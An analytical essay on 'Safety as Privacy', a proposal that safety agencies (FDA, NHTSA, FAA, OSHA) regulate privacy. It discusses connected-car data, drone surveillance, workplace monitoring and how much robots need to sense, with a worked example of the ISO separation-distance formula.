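By 2022 the FDA had accepted that cybersecurity was part of its job, but it mostly gave manufacturers nonbinding advice. It said, for example, that following its recommendations on encryption and authentication might make approval more likely. Froomkin and colleagues would make this advice a condition of approval. They would also require security labeling, a report on risks before a device goes on sale, and regular reports on new vulnerabilities for as long as people use the device.

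Much of this became law almost at once, but Congress did it. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, passed in December 2022, applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer seeking approval must now:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure
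- provide updates and patches
- list the software components inside

The article can't have been the source of section 524B, because senators had introduced a similar bill, the PATCH Act, that spring. The section's enactment also doesn't show that the FDA could have imposed the same requirements alone. The agency had been asking Congress for explicit authority over device cybersecurity, which suggests that it was less sure of its existing powers than Froomkin, Arencibia and Colangelo-Trenner were. Section 524B is about security, so a manufacturer that sells its users' glucose readings to an advertiser does not obviously violate it.

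"Safety as Privacy" also proposes that the FDA oversee fitness trackers and similar wearables, which the agency leaves alone if they are low-risk and meant only for general wellness. The article cites a breach at Fitbit that exposed where customers regularly ran and what time they usually went to sleep, information a stalker could use. In January 2026 the FDA instead loosened its wellness policy, so that some wearables that estimate blood pressure can also go without its oversight, as long as their makers don't sell them for diagnosing or treating disease.

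The FTC has done a little to fill the gap. In 2024 it amended its Health Breach Notification Rule, which Congress had originally ordered in 2009, to make clear that the makers of many health apps and trackers must tell users when someone obtains their data without permission, including when the company itself shares it. The rule helps the runner find out that a stranger may know her route, but only after her data has been disclosed.

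### Connected cars

In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it at 70 miles per hour. They turned on the air conditioning, music and wipers, then cut the transmission, so the car slowed to a stop on the highway. At low speeds they could also shut off the engine or disable the brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles, so existing safety law worked reasonably well once the researchers had demonstrated the problem.

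Data collection has been harder to fit into NHTSA's work. Connected cars record where people go and how they brake, and may copy messages and contacts from a phone the driver connects. NHTSA has acknowledged that drivers will probably consider much of this data sensitive. But it maintains that its statute does not cover "general privacy and cybersecurity unrelated to safety", and treats the FTC as the main privacy agency. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized NHTSA for not clearly defining its role in the privacy of vehicle data.

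Congress defined "motor vehicle safety" as performance that protects the public from an unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident, but added that it "includes nonoperational safety". "Safety as Privacy" argues that this addition lets NHTSA deal with injuries that have nothing to do with crashes. It must be right about that much, or the words would add nothing. A parked car that catches fire is an obvious example. A car that reports a woman's new address to a violent former partner is a harder one, because the danger comes from a person who reads a record, perhaps weeks later and in another city.

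Froomkin and colleagues are too quick to think there is "no real need to decide this question" once one accepts that privacy is often a form of safety, because the harm to the stalking victim must still fit the definition of *motor vehicle* safety. Perhaps it does. Transmitting its position every few minutes is part of how the car performs, and a rule could change that by requiring a button that lets her stop the transmission. As with the thermostat, a rule against selling stored records would be much harder to defend.

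"Safety as Privacy" proposes that NHTSA require yearly cybersecurity audits, outside testing, a plan for responding to attacks, and encryption of data in the car and data sent from it. Manufacturers would have to publish clear summaries of what data they collect, how long they keep it and who gets it. Drivers could opt out of some kinds of data collection, particularly of personal information that does little to make the car safer.

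General Motors now has to offer something similar, but because of a settlement with the FTC. In January 2025 the FTC accused GM and its OnStar subsidiary of collecting and selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles. Such data can affect what a driver pays for insurance. The agency said GM had used a misleading process to enroll customers and had not clearly told them what its Smart Driver feature collected. The FTC alleged both deception and unfairness, and finalized the settlement on January 14, 2026, according to Crooks and Hintze in *FTC Finalizes Order Against GM and OnStar Over Driver Data*.

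The order bans GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders and insurers. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency responders. Customers can ask for a copy of their data or have it deleted, and can opt out of most collection of location and driving data.

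On consent, the FTC's order against GM is stricter than the opt-out the authors proposed for NHTSA, and the FTC needed no new statute to issue it. But it is an example of the case-by-case enforcement they consider inadequate. Other carmakers can read the order as a warning, but it does not bind them. It also might not help the woman with the violent partner, even if she drives a GM car, because GM may ask him for consent if the account is in his name.

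The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a bill in Congress, addresses her situation in a section on survivors of domestic abuse (ITS America, *Surface Transportation Reauthorization*, 2026). After a survivor's request, a carmaker would have two business days to cut off the abuser's access to the car's connected services. A House committee approved the bill on May 21, 2026, as its vehicle safety contribution to a larger transportation package. The committee put control over a car's data in the same bill as automatic braking, which somewhat supports the article's idea of what safety includes, but doesn't show that NHTSA already has the power to write such a rule.

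Other members of Congress want broader laws on car data. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Burlison would require manufacturers to get an owner's written consent to access or sell vehicle data. Park (2026) reports in *Merkley Relaunches Effort to Protect Driver’s Privacy* that Senator Jeff Merkley reintroduced his Car Privacy Rights Act in October. In *On the Road to Risk*, the advocacy group EPIC credits recent state laws and federal enforcement with some progress, but still sees major gaps, with greater risks for targets of domestic violence.

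### The drunk-driving mandate

Meanwhile, in a 2021 infrastructure law, Congress ordered NHTSA to increase driver monitoring by requiring technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving. The system must be passive, so the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. It could measure alcohol with breath or touch sensors, or infer impairment from the driver's eyes and the car's movements.

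The safety case is strong, since crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of all US traffic deaths, according to NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. But the deadline of November 15, 2024 "passed without action", Dingell and Lujan (2025) complained in a letter to the agency. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, an opinion column hostile to the mandate, reported on October 24 that NHTSA had still issued no regulations. Rumors that every new car will soon have a government "kill switch" are therefore wrong, and Consumer Reports rejects them in the headline of *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*.

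The main obstacle is accuracy. NHTSA found no commercially available system that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year. That may be an underestimate, since an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 227 million. These errors would include stranding sober people and letting drunk people drive.

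NHTSA also lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it must address before it can propose a rule. It recognizes that a safety device can create a privacy problem, but it treats privacy as a condition the rule must satisfy. "Safety as Privacy" argues that the agency should treat the loss of privacy as a danger in its own right. The statute's definition of the technology doesn't require a car to store or transmit the information it collects about the driver, so the agency could forbid both in the same rule. That would be easier to defend in court than a general privacy rule for cars, because Congress has explicitly told the agency to regulate this equipment.

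The administration has proposed a different way to protect drivers from connected cars. In July the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) asked Congress for a "Freedom Car" provision that would stop any government from requiring vehicles to be able to transmit data wirelessly. Carmakers could still choose to build such vehicles. The provision would not have stopped GM from collecting its customers' driving data through Smart Driver, because no federal mandate required GM to collect it.

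## Drones, monitored workplaces and robots that need sensors to be safe

For more than a decade the FAA has refused to treat spying by drone as a safety problem. EPIC asked it in 2012 to write privacy rules for drones. The agency answered in 2014 that privacy was "not an immediate safety concern", and in February 2015 it said the subject was beyond the scope of its proposed rule for small commercial drones. EPIC went to court twice. The first case failed in May 2016 because EPIC had challenged the refusal too late, according to Hunton's *Privacy Provisions Not Included in Small Drone Rule*.

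The second suit challenged the final rule, which the FAA published that June. "Safety as Privacy" discloses that Froomkin advised EPIC in this case. The FAA argued that it had "never extended its administrative reach" to cameras and other sensors unrelated to safe flight. It also said it had no power to regulate privacy between third parties, such as a drone's operator and the people below. EPIC replied that the agency was reading the word "hazard" in the drone statute too narrowly.

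The court dismissed the case in June 2018 without deciding who was right. It found that EPIC lacked standing because it hadn't shown that the rule would injure EPIC or any of its members. EPIC had submitted sworn statements from two members of its advisory board, one in Florida and one in Boston, who feared losing their privacy as drones spread. Writing for the court in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Sentelle (2018) found the feared harm too speculative. For the two to be harmed, the rule would have to bring more drones to their cities, the drones would have to carry cameras and record, and the recording would have to invade their privacy. The FAA's power over drone spying is therefore still an open question, but it will be hard for anyone to force the agency to use any such power, since people can rarely prove in advance that a drone will film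 them.

### Bans and warning lights

Froomkin and colleagues call the FAA's position an error. They cite a Utah drone operator convicted of voyeurism after a man saw a drone outside his bathroom window, followed it to a church parking lot and found footage of people in their homes. In Britain, a man went to jail for repeatedly using a drone to watch his ex-girlfriend's home. Froomkin and colleagues suggest that the FAA ban low-altitude surveillance of private property without consent, low flights over private property without consent, and using a drone to follow someone.

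The FAA has a statute that suits these proposals better than its general duty to promote aviation safety. The agency's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) for its newest drone proposal cites a provision that requires it to regulate the flight of aircraft for purposes that include "protecting individuals and property on the ground". A ban on using a drone to follow a woman down the street would regulate flight and protect an individual on the ground, but a rule about what the operator later does with the footage is much harder to fit under that provision. The FAA could answer that Congress was thinking of falling aircraft, and after *Loper Bright* a judge might give some weight to how consistently the agency has held that view.

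The bans are also broad. A delivery drone crossing a suburb passes over hundreds of properties, and its operator can't realistically get permission from every household. In *Drone Debate*, Froomkin describes defending a consent requirement in *The Wall Street Journal* against law professor Ryan Calo, who wanted to allow overflights to encourage innovation. Banning surveillance also raises free-speech problems. Froomkin and Colangelo conceded in 2014 that operators who stay off private property may have a First Amendment right to take at least some photographs.

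Their other idea is to require drones that carry cameras or similar equipment to have special markings or running lights, so that people below know what the drone can do. "Safety as Privacy" supports this with a long passage on why people reasonably fear unfamiliar robots, and credits the passage to pages 57 to 67 of *Privacy as Safety*. The citation must be wrong, because *Privacy as Safety* starts on page 141 of its volume. The source appears to be Froomkin and Colangelo's *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), which starts on page 1 and covers this subject.

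That article asks when someone may lawfully damage a robot. *Self-defense against overflying drones*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, summarized an early draft. The law treats a robot as property, so a person who reasonably fears for her safety, her belongings or her privacy may use proportionate force against it. But she usually can't tell whether the drone over her garden has a camera or who is flying it, and the law will excuse more overreaction when she can know less. She is also supposed to weigh the harm she fears against the drone's value, so, as Froomkin pointed out in GE's *Robot Law* (2016), "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it". To reduce the guesswork, he and Colangelo proposed warning lights, serial numbers, radio identification chips, a registry of owners and a ban on armed robots.

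This gives the FAA a reason to require markings that doesn't depend on any theory of privacy. Shooting at a drone endangers people below, who could be hit by a stray bullet or the falling drone. According to EPIC's *APA Comments* (2025), the FAA has reported that drone operators described threats, some involving firearms. If markings would prevent some of these confrontations, they are an ordinary air-safety measure, and probably the easiest of the article's drone proposals to defend in court. The roboticists Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson also note, in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), that people may lawfully defend themselves even against a robot guaranteed to be harmless if they perceive it as a threat.

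Markings would do less for privacy. Most drones have cameras, so nearly all of them would carry a light that means "camera on board," and the light wouldn't tell a woman in her garden whether a drone was filming her. A stalker could also tape over the light. Froomkin and Colangelo warned in 2014 that even a fairly small number of cheats could make the markings dangerous to rely on, and they proposed penalties like those for tampering with a license plate.

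### Remote ID and the newest drone rule

Most drones must now broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which the FAA compares to a digital license plate. The signal contains an identifying number, the drone's position, altitude and speed, and the location of either the control station or the takeoff point. Most personal wireless devices within range can receive it, according to the FAA's *Executive Summary Final Rule on Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft (Part 89)* (2020), so "Safety as Privacy" is mistaken when it says that this information goes "only to law enforcement, not the public". The FAA restricts only the link between the identifying number and the registered owner, which it can share with authorized law enforcement and national security personnel.

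So the woman in the garden may be able to find out where the pilot is standing, though not his name or whether he is filming. This is more than the article gives the FAA credit for. It also reduces the pilot's privacy and perhaps his safety, since an angry neighbor with the right app can walk up to him. EPIC wants the signal to identify the operator, the purpose of the flight and the drone's sensors, and to reach as far as the drone can collect information about people.

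The FAA's newest proposal, Part 108, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, for example to deliver packages or inspect railroads. The agency published it in August 2025 and has until December 7, 2026, to issue the final version. On December 3 it was still under White House review, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The privacy assessment that accompanied the proposal mainly covers information that manufacturers, operators and data companies would submit to the FAA, such as names and addresses. Federal law requires this kind of assessment when an agency collects personal data, and the assessment has little to do with what a drone records over someone's house. EPIC asked the FAA to make operators publish their own privacy assessments and collect only the data that a flight needs. An operator inspecting a railroad by drone,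 for instance, could black out the neighboring backyards in the video. EPIC also objected that the proposal seemed not to limit how the private companies that route drone traffic could use the flight data they receive.

EPIC asked the FAA for data minimization only "to the extent of its authorities", and asked it to urge Congress to require minimization as well. This is more cautious than "Safety as Privacy", which confidently argues that the FAA already has the power it needs.

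### Monitoring at work

Froomkin and colleagues have support from OSHA itself, which wrote in a 2001 rule on how employers record injuries that its statute "is concerned with both physical and mental injuries and illnesses". The same rule requires employers to leave a worker's name off the injury log in sensitive cases, including sexual assaults and mental illnesses. This small privacy protection would have helped their argument, because it shows that OSHA has already written a privacy rule of sorts under its safety statute.

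Limiting surveillance would be a bigger step because, since a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, OSHA has had to show that a health standard addresses a significant risk of harm. Most of the evidence in "Safety as Privacy" is about how much data employers collect. In a 2018 survey of more than 200 large companies, over half used some nontraditional form of monitoring, such as analyzing emails or collecting biometric data (measurements of the body). Some software photographs employees through their webcams every ten minutes, including at home. In another survey, only 32 percent of workers said they had consented to their employer's use of workplace data. These figures are a good reason to worry about consent, but they don't show that anyone became ill or got hurt.

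Other research partly fills this gap. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring slightly increased workers' stress and did not improve their performance. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office reviewed the research and found that monitoring can warn workers about hazards or health problems, but can also cause anxiety or push people to work so fast that they injure themselves. These injuries are probably OSHA's best basis for a rule, because they are physical and arise from the work itself, which also helps answer the objection that defeated its vaccine rule in *NFIB v. OSHA*. But a rule to prevent them would have to limit the pace of work, or how employers use monitoring to enforce it, because workers with a right to see their data could still hurt themselves trying to meet a quota.

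"Safety as Privacy" mostly proposes rules about data. OSHA could limit biometric and other surveillance, and require employers to secure the data they collect and name an executive responsible for it. Outside auditors would check how companies collect and store the data. Workers could see their records, correct mistakes and ask for deletion. Froomkin, Arencibia and Colangelo-Trenner would ideally let workers enforce their employer's privacy policy too, but concede that such liability rules "may well exceed OSHA's authority". They are right to be careful, since the statute doesn't enlarge or diminish the legal rights and liabilities of employers and employees over workplace injuries. Without the power to enforce the policy themselves, workers would have to rely on OSHA's inspectors.

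OSHA does not appear to have proposed any of this, but states have done more. "Safety as Privacy" models its proposed access and deletion rights on California's privacy law, which has fully covered employees' data since January 2023. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed another bill that would have restricted using automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

### When safety depends on sensing

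Some monitoring protects people's safety. A robot arm that works next to people has to detect them to avoid hitting them, and better detection can make it safer. "Safety as Privacy" barely discusses this case. The closest it comes is in its proposals for cars, where the authors accept that manufacturers and mechanics may need some data on how a vehicle performs. They say that in many cases the car could store this data in an on-board "black box" instead of constantly transmitting it.

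Cars already store some data locally. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash, and under a 2015 federal law that data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Local storage would keep the data away from brokers, at least until somebody downloads it, but it would make it harder for a manufacturer to notice that the same part is failing in thousands of cars.

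The black box is about where data goes after the machine has collected it. Robots raise an earlier question: how much a machine needs to know about a person to avoid hurting her. For industrial robots, the International Organization for Standardization gives a fairly precise answer. Its 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 took over, describes how to calculate a protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot must slow down or stop. In simplified notation:

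S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can move toward the robot while it reacts and stops.
- Sr is how far the robot moves while it reacts, before it starts braking.
- Ss is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's own position.

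Suppose a robot arm is moving toward a worker at 1 meter per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a stop, so Sr is 0.10 meters and Ss is 0.15. Let C be 0.20 meters, Zd 0.10 and Zr 0.01. If the robot can't measure how fast the worker is moving, it has to assume a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second. In 0.4 seconds she could cover 0.64 meters, and the total is:

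0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 1.20 meters

If the robot measures her speed as 0.5 meters per second, Sh falls to 0.20 meters and the total to 0.76 meters. Better sensing therefore lets the robot keep working when she is 44 centimeters closer, though a careful designer would add a margin in case she speeds up.

The calculation doesn't depend on who she is. The robot needs her position and speed, and a laser scanner can measure both without recording her face. An employer who wants to keep video of her, or use it to count her breaks, therefore needs a justification other than collision avoidance. This is a quantified example of data minimization, and one like it would have made the article stronger.

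### Robots in the home

Homes are a harder case because the ISO formula is for industrial robots, which usually do a known job in a known place. A household robot has to tell a toy from a sleeping cat, and it may need to recognize a medicine bottle by its label. Cameras are good at this, but they also capture everything else in the room.

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. When Joanna Stern tried it for *The Wall Street Journal*, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it remotely. 1X planned to offer buyers the same kind of help with tasks the robot couldn't yet do alone, which would let a stranger see inside their homes through its cameras. The company said operators would need the owner's permission, owners could put parts of the home off limits, and software could blur people in the video.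 The owner's permission doesn't cover guests or cleaners, who may not know that anyone is watching.

Processing the images on board would protect privacy most, because no video would leave the house. It can also make the robot safer. If the arm in the earlier example had to send its images to a distant server, and this added 0.2 seconds to its reaction time, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second would cover another 0.32 meters and the arm another 0.20. The separation distance would grow from 1.20 to 1.72 meters. Collision avoidance should therefore run on the robot regardless of privacy. The drawbacks of processing everything on board are that the robot needs a more powerful computer, no remote operator can help when it gets stuck, and the manufacturer learns less from its mistakes.

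As a compromise, data minimization can give the operator a blurred or simplified picture. That may be enough to load a dishwasher, but the operator might not notice that a blurred person on the floor is in pain. Coarser sensing also makes positions less certain. If Zd in the example rose from 0.10 to 0.30 meters, the robot would have to stay 1.40 meters away. It makes more sense to give the collision system precise measurements and blur only what people see, though the software will sometimes fail to blur someone.

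Deleting sensor data doesn't interfere with a robot's work, but it can destroy evidence. If a robot knocks over an elderly man, his family will want to know whether it failed to detect him or detected him and didn't stop. A robot could continually overwrite its last 30 seconds of data and save them only after a collision or an emergency stop, much as a car's recorder does. Investigators could then examine the moments before the accident, but perhaps not the small errors during the week that led up to it. A longer log of distances, speeds and faults, without images, would help them trace those errors. Even this log would show when people were at home, so it should stay on the robot unless there is an accident to investigate.

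Visible signals are inexpensive and barely affect safety or accident investigation, but the light on a robot that has to sense whenever it moves would be on constantly, and people would soon ignore it. A guest would learn much more from a separate light for a remote operator. The sensor-off switch that Froomkin and colleagues want for household devices would also have to stop a robot from moving, because a robot that moves with its sensors off can hurt someone, whereas a thermostat merely works less well.
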